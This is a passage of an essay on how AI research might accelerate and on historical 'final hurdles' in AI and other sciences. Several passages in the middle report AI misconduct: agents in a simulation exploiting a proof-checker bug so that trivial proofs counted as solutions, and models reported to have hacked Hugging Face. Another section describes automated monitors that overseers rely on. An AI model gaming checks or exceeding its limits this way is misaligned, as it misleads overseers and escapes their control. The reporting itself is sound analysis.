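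Experiments already use most of the computing power for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research computing went to the final training runs of its products, and the rest to experiments. The paper puts growth in the total supply of AI chips at about 3.3 times a year. If AI produced ten times as many ideas worth a large test, while computing power for tests grew 3.3 times, only about a third of those ideas would be tested.

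AI might ease the shortage of computing power by designing better experiments, so that researchers need fewer of them. It is unclear how far extra thinking can make up for missing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues review one attempt to estimate this from changes in relative prices, but the results were inconclusive.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing power. They multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve with extra research effort, how much more effective that effort becomes with more capable AI, and how much more capable AI becomes with better algorithms. Each round of improvement is larger than the last if the product is above one, and smaller if it is below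 one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining the results of many tests into one score. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9%.

A loop at 60% of the required strength would die out without new ideas from outside, but it can still multiply the gains from those ideas by about two and a half. If one such idea makes algorithms 10% more efficient, the loop adds roughly another 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. The 9% is also based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which tend to be too high. But Cunningham and colleagues find that the return has been rising lately and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

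Even a loop above the threshold could stall. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that process 100 times more efficient, training still uses just over half as much computing power as before, and further improvement to the same process saves almost nothing. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computing power instead of time. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new network designs.

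AI could also speed up progress in only some areas. It might become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can measure the result, without getting much better at law or management. Developers would then see rapid progress on their own tests but little progress on some of the steps towards AGI.

Progress can still be fast without a self-sustaining loop. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even while each further improvement takes more work, as long as enough contributors work in parallel and share what they learn. AI companies have been adding staff and chips quickly, but they can't keep up that pace forever.

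### Seven possible frictions

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow the move from AGI to superintelligence. Most of them could also slow the remaining work before AGI. The evidence from current research is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

| Possible friction | What current research suggests |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Less of a problem where computers can check answers |
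| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Experiments already use most research computing |
| Neural networks turn out to be insufficient | Hard to detect while incremental work still pays off |
| Research gets harder | AI's help doesn't yet make up for this by itself |
| AI can't form new concepts | Largely untested, because people still choose the problems |
| Evaluation can't keep up | Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic |
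| Society or developers deliberately slow down | OpenAI paused some training in 2026 |

Genewein and colleagues think the growing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly. Keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. A company with capable artificial researchers could start 18 times as many within hours or weeks. But if they all shared the same chips for their experiments, each would have an eighteenth as much computing power as before. Genewein and colleagues accept that even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for increasingly large experiments, so their argument is much stronger for thinking than for testing.

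They worry that today's systems may struggle to form new concepts, because these systems learn mostly from ideas that people have already put into words. They doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. This thought experiment is close to the test that Hassabis proposed. They add that new concepts have to be tested against the physical world, and that this testing can't be hurried. This would slow biology severely but AI research less, because the systems being studied run on computers.

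Evaluation is the best-supported example of what slows research. As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who used to spend one day a week on review would need the whole working week to review five times as much code, and wouldn't have time to review eight times as much. AI can take over some of the checking, but it still misses many bugs. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

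Automated checks can also fail in ways that extra speed makes worse. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. Because the checker counted the trivial replacements as solutions, the group appeared to be solving hard problems faster than ever.

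### Alignment as a limiting step

The same failure can delay development when it happens outside a simulation. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. A developer may therefore have to stop work on a more capable model because the current one doesn't stay within its limits.

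A pause for alignment work delays a project proportionally more as AI speeds up everything else. If a model takes 24 weeks to develop, a four-week pause makes the project 17% longer. If AI cuts the work to about five weeks, the same pause makes it more than 80% longer. Alignment could therefore become the bottleneck even if it gets no harder.

OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence that alignment is the hardest step. It shows that OpenAI considered its safeguards inadequate at the time. Engineers might fix the safeguards by building a more secure test environment, which would contain a badly aligned model without making it better aligned. Competition also affects how long a company is willing to stop. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company would mostly change who is ahead.

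Supervision is already largely automated. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and an online monitor checked each action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review by AI, and about 50 of those went to people. People would have to read 2,000 times as much to cover everything flagged. A dangerous pattern that the AI reviewers misjudge is therefore unlikely to reach a person.

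Anthropic also reported that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI carried out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that work which helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability, so the true share may be higher. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a leading model, so a low share doesn't show that alignment is short of resources.

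The best argument against treating alignment as a lasting bottleneck is that AI can work on it too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

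Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents worked about ten times as many. The agents could also make full use of a score that people had already designed. In much of alignment, the unsolved part is working out what to measure, since a model that behaves well in every test may behave differently elsewhere. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which are the ones a company has to align.

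## Final hurdles in the history of AI

Company records, opinions and test scores mostly concern steps that nobody has finished. The history of AI also includes problems that people called decisive and somebody later solved, so we can check how much each solution mattered. The results varied widely across machine translation, chess, self-driving cars and a test of common sense.

### Machine translation

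On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how it worked. The dictionary held 250 word stems and endings with code numbers attached, and the program had six rules for using the codes. Russian reverses the word order of "major general", so the dictionary gave the Russian for "general" the code 21 and the Russian for "major" the code 110. Whenever the program reached a 110, it looked back for a 21 and swapped the two words if it found one. Another rule chose between two English meanings by checking the next item, so the stem *ugl-* became "angle" before one ending and "coal" before another.

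Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said the experiment had definitely established that machine translation was feasible. He predicted it might be working in important fields in "five, perhaps three, years". One newspaper reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. On this view, the decisive hurdle was showing that a machine could translate at all, and the rest was adding words and rules.

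But the demonstration had avoided most of the difficulties. Its sentences included no questions or negatives, no Russian item had more than two English equivalents, and the team wrote many of the codes specifically for the sentences being demonstrated. When Georgetown received money for a full project in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

Bar-Hillel was the first person to work mainly on machine translation, but by the end of the 1950s he no longer believed in the goal of fully automatic, high-quality translation. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, observes that researchers had solved many problems quickly, but only the simplest ones. He gives his main argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy looks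 for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen, but no dictionary or rule of grammar contains that fact. Colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he considered absurd because people know an unlimited number of facts. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs, for example, also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on.

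He also explained why the remaining gap looked small. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have 30,000 possible English versions. If a program settles all but four words and leaves three choices for each of those, only 81 (3⁴) versions remain, so the program seems to have done more than 99% of the work. But picking one version out of 30,000 takes about fifteen yes-or-no decisions, and picking one out of 81 still takes more than six. By this measure about 40% of the work remains, and the program's methods couldn't handle it.

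In 1966 a committee advising the US agencies that funded the research reached a similar verdict. Its report, ALPAC (1966), concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human editing and that "none is in immediate prospect". In one test, people reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee also noted that the sentences translated in 1954 were more readable than output from ten years later. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the 1954 program could handle only the sentences it was built for, while the later systems worked on unprepared text. Quality seemed to fall because researchers had moved on to the real task. After the report, the US government largely stopped funding machine translation research for about twenty years.

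Researchers eventually solved the problem by letting programs learn from examples. Around 1990, researchers at IBM had a program compare the English and French records of the Canadian parliament to estimate which words and phrases correspond. In the 2010s, this method was replaced by neural networks, which could take a whole sentence into account. Language models now translate ordinary text between widely used languages very well, though they do worse with languages that have little written material to learn from. They can also handle the toy box example, because they learned a great deal about the sizes of things by learning to predict text, without anyone writing them an encyclopedia.

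Few of the hand-written rules survived in these systems, but the learning methods proved useful far beyond translation. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Machine translation, which many people had given up on in 1966, therefore produced the network design behind today's language models.

### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. The following year, he, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

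They planned to do it by imitating people. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes their estimate that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions before moving. A program would therefore need good heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which moves to examine. Their program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Deep Blue relied much less on choosing which moves to examine, and searched up to about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 35ⁿ possible sequences of n moves, counting both players' moves. A program that checked them all would reach 36 billion positions in just under seven moves. But once a program has found one reply that refutes a move,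 it can ignore the other replies, which in the best case lets it look about twice as far ahead. Deep Blue then scored the positions it reached with formulas that IBM's engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters.

This method works because the rules of chess define every legal move, both players can see the whole board, and each game has a clear result. Nobody can list every possible move in a negotiation or a scientific project. The method didn't even work for the board game Go, which has about 250 legal moves per turn. Searching 36 billion Go positions would cover only the next four or five moves, and simply counting the pieces doesn't show who is ahead. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat one of the world's best Go players, by combining search with neural networks trained to judge positions.

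Search therefore carried over to later AI as one component, but most of the chess-specific work did not. Arthur Samuel had a program playing reasonable draughts by 1955, and a later version that could learn beat a former Connecticut champion. Simon's group had picked chess as the decisive problem, but Samuel's work on learning in draughts was closer to the methods that later spread through AI.

Simon's prediction that a computer would prove an important theorem came true about as late as his prediction that one would become chess champion. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. His prediction that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs has not come true. Simon had also said that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future", and Deep Blue's victory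 did almost nothing to bring that closer.

### Self-driving cars

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cross part of the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered less than eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's came first. Two years later six vehicles finished a course on the streets of a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic rules and deal with other vehicles. A team from Carnegie Mellon University won.

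Google hired leading members of both winning teams and started its own project in 2009. Many people in the industry now regarded the basic problem as solved and expected products soon. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people could use driverless cars within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk wrongly predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

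The contests had tested ordinary driving, but a commercial service also has to deal with rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress falling off a lorry. Suppose a car can't handle 1,000 kinds of odd situation, and each kind comes up once in 10 million miles. The car will get into trouble about every 10,000 miles. If engineers fix each kind as soon as a test car meets it, about seven will be left after 50 million miles of testing, and the car will get into trouble only every 1.5 million miles.

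Suppose instead that there are 100,000 kinds of rare situation, each a hundred times rarer. This car also gets into trouble every 10,000 miles at first, but after the same 50 million miles of testing, it still gets into trouble about every 10,500 miles. Two cars can therefore have the same record after a successful demonstration and be decades apart in readiness. Karpathy's march of nines describes the pace at one company, and the number of rare situations helps explain why such a pace is hard to predict.

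The forecasts for 2020 were partly right. In October of that year, Waymo, as Google's project is now called, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Expanding to more places took much longer. According to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), the service operated in 14 cities by September 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day. In late October, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

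Waymo's researchers have published comparisons in which its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The company has an interest in the result, and its cars drive only where it has chosen to operate. Deaths are too rare for a quick comparison. The US has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to cover about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it had a lower death rate than human drivers.

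Lowering costs has become a further step. Hubbard reports that Waymo drives nearly half of its miles in California without a passenger, so each mile with a passenger requires almost two miles of driving, a ratio that better driving alone won't improve.

Much of the early work on driverless cars carried over to the later services. The contests trained many of the engineers who built them, and methods for combining measurements from cameras, lasers and other sensors remained useful. The contest winners had solved problems that every driverless car has to solve, but the forecasters underestimated the problems that were left.

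### The Winograd schemas

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The two sentences differ by only that word, so grammar doesn't determine what "it" means. A reader has to know how objects fit into containers, which is almost the same knowledge that Bar-Hillel's toy box example required.

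In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*). He hoped that a machine would need common sense to do well on the pairs, and that nobody would have to judge a conversation.

Guessing gets half the answers right on the original 285 Winograd schema examples. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on them scored 57.1% in 2018, about 20 more correct answers than guessing would give. In 2019 RoBERTa, a language model with extra training on this kind of problem, scored 90.1%, which is close to human performance.

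Researchers did not agree that the model had common sense. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* argues that programs without human-level intelligence can exploit weaknesses in the test. In "The lions ate the zebras because they were predators", a program can pick the lions because "lions" and "predators" often occur together. Levesque wanted to exclude such sentences, but they are easy to write by accident. Some researchers proposed making the program choose an explanation as well as an answer, but that would make good questions even harder to write. Free-form explanations would be harder to mark.

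A program that scores 90% must be responding to the word that changes between the two sentences of a pair. If it ignored that word, it would give the same answer to both sentences and get exactly one right. To average 90%, it must get both right in at least 80% of the pairs. But it could reach 90% by learning which words go together, without being able to work out whether a particular trophy would fit into a particular suitcase.

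The methods that passed the test carried over very well to later language models, which also learn from large amounts of text. These models can explain their answers and handle many everyday situations that the test did not cover. These abilities are much better evidence of common sense than the 2019 score, although the models still make mistakes that a child would avoid. Projects to write down common-sense facts by hand contributed far less.

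### What lay behind each hurdle

Passing a hurdle brought people closest to their goal when the hurdle was part of the job itself. A driverless car has to follow a road and obey traffic rules, so success in the DARPA contests was progress towards a taxi service. The contests had left out rare situations, so handling those became a further step. The 1954 Georgetown translation demonstration also left out the harder cases, but its method couldn't be extended to them. Both demonstrations impressed the public, but they differed in how the systems did on material that their makers hadn't chosen. Stanford's car had driven a course that its team saw only shortly before the race, while the Georgetown team had picked its own sentences.

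Computers came to translate and play chess well through methods that the people who named these hurdles hadn't planned to use. Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs knowledge of the world, but he assumed people would have to supply it fact by fact. Simon's group was right that a program couldn't examine every possible game, but a fast enough machine didn't have to choose its moves as people do. In both cases, the estimates of difficulty applied to only one method. The same could be true of lasting memory if a good system of notes turns out to be enough.

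Some hurdles turn out to be unnecessary. Very little in language models came from Deep Blue, so mastering chess was not a necessary step towards them. One way to spot such hurdles in advance is to ask whether a system could reach the goal without passing them. Even in 1957, someone could have imagined a capable office assistant that was bad at chess, but it is much harder to imagine one that forgot every instruction from the day before.

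These four cases are famous partly because there was a surprise behind each hurdle, so relying on them alone makes further hurdles seem more common than they are. Early translation researchers also needed a machine that could read print. In 1957 one of them, Erwin Reifler, expected a device that could read a whole page at a glance within about two years. Bar-Hillel thought five years more likely, and in 1965 Dreyfus reported that there was still no versatile reader in sight. Today an ordinary phone can read most printed pages. The work took much longer than expected, but once it was done, no great further problem appeared for ordinary print, and few people mention it as a lesson about AI.

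### The sceptics' record

The usual reply to this history is that the sceptics were wrong too. Dreyfus's 1965 report is a good test because it says which kinds of activity digital computers could and couldn't handle:

| Kind of activity | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, trial-and-error mazes | Programmable | Programs could already do this in 1965 |
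| Simple formal systems | Draughts, noughts and crosses | Programmable | In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play in draughts leads to a draw |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, harder theorems | Programmable only to a small extent | Programs beat leading players at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 |
| Informal activities | Riddles, natural translation, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Out of reach | Vision improved sharply from 2012, and language models now handle riddles and translation |

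Dreyfus did well on what researchers would achieve soon. He doubted Simon's ten-year forecasts when several prominent people thought them reasonable, and all four failed. He also noticed that early successes came from tasks where a program could work through the possibilities one by one. But he wrote that "the boundary is near", and on chess he was soon embarrassed. A program called Mac Hack, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, beat him in 1967. (He had written that no program could play even amateur chess, which was a description of 1965 and not a claim that none ever would.)

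Dreyfus's deeper mistake was to treat the limits of rule-based programs as limits of digital computers. He argued that people notice what matters without checking every possibility, tolerate ambiguity and see which features of a problem are essential. He concluded that machines would need "computers of an entirely different sort" to do the same. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who imagined a computer whose individual components would have no easily described function. This fairly describes a neural network, in which a single weight usually means nothing by itself, but neural networks run on digital computers. Even if Dreyfus was right about the kind of processing needed, he was wrong about more than the hardware, because he told readers that nobody could work directly on building intelligent machines until the new computers existed.

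Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy to argue that researchers should stop and look for a deeper level to work at. Alchemists failed for centuries to turn lead into gold, and physicists later did it by working on the atomic nucleus. A better lesson from this history is that a long record of failure with one method is little evidence of whether another will work.

Bar-Hillel's record is similarly mixed. In 1960 he claimed that no imaginable program could work out the meaning of "pen" in his example. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) described himself as one of a growing minority who were quite certain that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. He also warned researchers against overestimating statistics, which later became the basis of successful systems. Yet in his 1960 survey he wrote that machines unable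 to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never consistently produce high-quality translations. That was a much better guide to the next sixty years than Dostert's forecast or his own prediction that machine translation would never approach human quality.

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were good at finding what the programs of their day lacked, but much worse at judging whether anyone could supply it. Today's critics may likewise be right that language models lack lasting memory or dependable reasoning. To show that supplying either one is the hardest step left, they would also need evidence about methods other than those that have already failed.

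## Final hurdles in other sciences and technologies

Relying on famous cases can make people greatly overestimate how often a supposed last hurdle is followed by another. Suppose 100 projects each reach what people call the last hurdle, and for 80 of them it really is. If writers retell half of the 20 disappointments but only one in twenty of the successes, readers will hear about ten disappointments and four successes. They will think another hurdle followed in 71% of projects, when the true figure is 20%.

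We can't tell from a handful of cases how often a supposed last hurdle is really the last. But if some of the cases are successes, we can use them to check whether anyone at the time could have told a real last hurdle from a false one.

### Powered flight

In September 1901 Wilbur Wright, an Ohio bicycle maker, told a society of engineers which problems remained in building a flying machine. *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901) divides the difficulties into wings, power, and balancing and steering in the air. Wright considered wings and power largely solved. An 8,000-pound machine had already lifted itself off the ground, but nobody could balance or steer it. Compared with control, he said, "all other difficulties are of minor importance".

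Engineers had recently ranked the problems differently. Octave Chanute, who introduced the lecture, recalled that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, so most people who looked into flight gave up for lack of a light enough motor. By 1901 the figure had fallen to 10 pounds.

Control was hard because any change in the wind or the wing's angle moves the point where the lift effectively acts. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal kept his balance by shifting his body, and made some 2,000 glides before a fall killed him in 1896. Wilbur Wright worked out that these added up to only about five hours in the air, and thought lack of practice was the main reason the problem had gone unsolved for so long. He and Orville planned gliders that would allow much more practice, and steered them by twisting the wings.

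The same lecture contains evidence that wing design was less complete than Wright claimed. The brothers' 1901 glider was supposed to carry a pilot, 240 pounds in all, in a 17-mile-an-hour wind. At the planned angle, that wind couldn't hold up the glider alone, which weighed 100 pounds. Wright suspected that his wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, that the standard figure for air pressure was at least 20% too large, and that Lilienthal's lift figure for that angle was nearly 50% too large. Lift depends on the square of the wind speed, so these errors together would leave 1/(1.15² × 1.2 × 1.5), or about 42%, of the expected lift. He had measured about a third of the expected lift. Stacking one wing above the other reduces lift somewhat, which could explain part of the difference.

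The brothers then tested small model wings in a wind tunnel and made their own tables. They also ran into a problem Wright hadn't listed. They had hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from shipbuilders but found none they could use. They had to work out their own, treating a propeller as a wing that travels in a circle. They flew in December 1903, 27 months after the lecture. By October 1905 they could stay up for more than half an hour.

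Wright was right that control was the main obstacle and wrong about how nearly finished the rest was. The forecast survived because the brothers could study the extra problems cheaply, with wind-tunnel tests that took minutes. In a later account carried by the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, they criticised the rival school, which included Samuel Langley, for putting expensive machinery on wings that nobody knew how to manage. Langley's 1903 engine was more than four times as powerful as theirs, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice. (It failed at launch, so nobody learned whether a pilot could have controlled it.)

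### Fusion

Fusion releases energy when light atomic nuclei merge. The usual fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. It must be hot enough and dense enough, for long enough, that the reactions heat it faster than it loses heat. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California does this by firing lasers at a tiny target, and the fuel stays together for less than a billionth of a second.

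In December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules (MJ) to a target and the fuel released 3.15 MJ (Notebookcheck reports the same yield). This was the first fusion experiment to release more energy than the lasers delivered. But the lasers drew about 300 MJ from the grid, and the fuel released only about 1% of that amount.

Later results were much better. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, reports that it produced 8.6 MJ of fusion energy from 2.08 MJ of laser energy in April 2025, a target gain (fusion energy divided by laser energy) of 4.13. An earlier test of the same target design had released 5 MJ, and the laboratory credits the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery.

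A power plant needs far more than this. For each unit of electricity that its lasers use, it produces

target gain × laser efficiency × generator efficiency

NIF's lasers turn about 0.7% of their electricity into light that reaches the target. If a power plant with these lasers converted 40% of its heat into electricity, it would need a target gain of about 370 just to power them. With 10% efficient lasers, it would need a gain of 25 to power them, or 100 for them to use only a quarter of its output.

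A laser fusion plant would also have to fire about ten times a second, while NIF fires about once a day. At a gain of 100, a 2 MJ pulse would produce 80 MJ of electricity, and the lasers would use 20 MJ of that. The remaining 60 MJ is about 17 kilowatt-hours, worth less than two dollars at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Each target would have to cost a fraction of that, and the plant would use nearly 900,000 a day. NIF's targets cost thousands of dollars. The plant would also have to make its own tritium, which hardly exists in nature, and its optics would have to last. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, says that damage to NIF's optics had led to a temporary limit on laser energy.

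Engineers had known about these requirements for decades, so nobody familiar with power-plant designs could have thought ignition was the last step. Ignition was much closer to the last step for NIF's main job, helping to maintain US nuclear weapons without test explosions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA and LLNL Advance Laser Upgrade for Nuclear Stockpile Mission* describes a plan to increase laser energy from 2.2 to 2.6 MJ for that purpose. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach* (2025) also presents a 2.4 MJ result as an advance for weapons research.

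### The human genome

In June 2000 President Clinton joined the leaders of the public Human Genome Project and the company Celera to announce a draft of the human genome, the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. He predicted that genome science would revolutionise the treatment of most diseases. The public project declared the sequence complete in April 2003, although about 8% was still missing.

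The machines of the time read several hundred letters at once, and software joined the pieces where they overlapped. Near the middle of each chromosome, a unit of about 171 letters repeats thousands of times. A 600-letter piece from there covers three or four copies and fits almost equally well in thousands of places. Researchers needed machines that could read tens of thousands of letters at once, so that each piece would include some of the rare differences between copies. They published the missing parts in 2022, except for those on the Y chromosome, which followed in 2023.

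Sequencing the last 8% of the human genome took another nineteen years, but most users didn't have to wait for it, because the 2003 sequence already covered nearly all the known genes. Medicine was held up by the work of finding out what the sequence does. This was hard because only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, and most common diseases involve many small genetic differences.

Sickle-cell disease shows how long it can take to get from a sequence to a treatment. Researchers traced the disease to a single change in one protein in the 1950s, but regulators did not approve the first gene-editing treatment until 2023. The genome sequence did help, because the treatment turns a fetal form of haemoglobin back on by editing a control gene, whose role researchers found by comparing the genomes of many people. Still, anyone who knew about sickle-cell disease in 2000 had good reason to doubt that reading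 the genome would soon lead to cures.

### Physics in the 1890s

Physicists at the end of the nineteenth century are the standard example of people who wrongly thought their work was nearly done. Lord Kelvin supposedly said in 1900 that physics had nothing new to discover and that only more precise measurement remained. Passon (2021), in *Kelvin's clouds*, reports that the sentence appears nowhere in Kelvin's writings. In a lecture that April, Kelvin described two "clouds" over the theory of heat and light. He didn't call them small, and he described one as "very dense". All thirteen accounts of the lecture that Passon found in textbooks and popular science books were inaccurate in some way. People are more likely to remember famous disappointments than other cases, and this example shows that they can also remember them wrongly.

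One of Lord Kelvin's two "clouds" was why experiments hadn't detected the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The other was equipartition, the rule that heat energy is shared equally among all the ways a molecule can move. *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (Montambaux, 2026) explains the problem using a molecule of two atoms, which has three ways to travel, two to rotate and two that belong to its vibration. Each should add R/2, where R is a constant, to the heat needed to warm a standard quantity of gas by one degree. The total should be 7R/2, but experiments gave about 5R/2, as if the molecules didn't vibrate.

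Albert Michelson, whose experiments had helped raise the ether problem, came closer to the legend. In his 1894 address *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, he said it was probable that "most of the grand underlying principles" were firmly established. In 1903 he called the chance that new discoveries would ever replace the fundamental laws "exceedingly remote". But he was arguing for precise measurement, because he expected small discrepancies to lead to discoveries. One of his examples was Neptune, which astronomers found after Urbain Le Verrier studied irregularities in the motion of Uranus.

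Michelson was right to expect discoveries from more precise measurement, but wrong to expect that they would leave the known laws of physics intact. Le Verrier had also noticed that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's laws predict, by about 43 seconds of arc per century on modern figures. He proposed an unseen planet, as he had for Uranus, but this time there wasn't one. Einstein explained the shift in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. The two discrepancies looked alike, and astronomers couldn't tell from their size that Uranus's was caused by an unseen planet and Mercury's required a new law.

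Kelvin chose his problems well, since relativity and quantum theory eventually solved them. But the solution to his equipartition problem came from work on a problem he hadn't mentioned. In 1900 experimenters in Berlin found that the accepted formula for light from hot bodies failed at low frequencies. Max Planck found a better formula, then derived it by assuming that matter exchanges energy with light in portions proportional to the light's frequency. In 1907 Einstein applied the idea to vibrating atoms. If the smallest portion is much larger than the energy available at room temperature, the vibration can't start and doesn't add to the heat capacity, leaving a heat capacity of 5R/2.

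Montambaux shows that leading physicists hesitated even then. In 1911 Lord Rayleigh still found it hard to accept that energy really comes in portions, and Planck himself set aside Einstein's proposal that light consists of them.

### Two mathematical proofs

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that only one step is left. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which are defined by a type of cubic equation. Andrew Wiles therefore knew that proving enough of the conjecture would prove the theorem. He announced a proof in June 1993. Within months a referee found a gap in one argument, and in September 1994 Wiles repaired it with the help of Richard Taylor.

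In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had a far more serious gap than Wiles's. It assumed that numbers in certain extended number systems factor into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do. Ernst Kummer had already shown that this isn't always true. Mathematicians never repaired Lamé's general argument, and the eventual proof, 147 years later, used a different approach. Wiles's argument also had a single gap, but nobody had shown that the missing claim was false.

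The classification of finite simple groups went less smoothly. A group is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the rotations of a cube. Simple groups can't be broken down into smaller ones, so their role among finite groups is similar to that of primes among whole numbers. Gorenstein (1978), in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, told an international congress that mathematicians had nearly finished a complete list. About 80% of an expected 5,000 pages already existed, and in one major part only a single family and 16 individual cases were open. He expected mathematicians to finish these within about a year. He also warned that the existing pages contained many local errors and that someone would have to re-examine the entire proof.

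*A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018) dates the announcement that the finite simple groups had been classified to 1983. But the analysis of the "quasithin" groups was incomplete. One mathematician had announced a solution in about 1980 but not published it, and years passed before others realised that his manuscript had gaps. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed the case in 2004, in two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages. Gorenstein's 1978 estimate had allowed only about 1,000 pages for all the remaining work.

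Whether the announcement was premature depends on what people wanted the theorem for. Aschbacher (2004), in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, says that mathematicians had been using the result since about 1980, and that almost none of the major problems in finite group theory from before then were still open. The repair helped those who wanted a complete proof, and they are still checking it. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) describes computer-checked proofs of some parts of the proof, including a theorem about groups of odd order whose proof fills about 250 of Gorenstein's pages.

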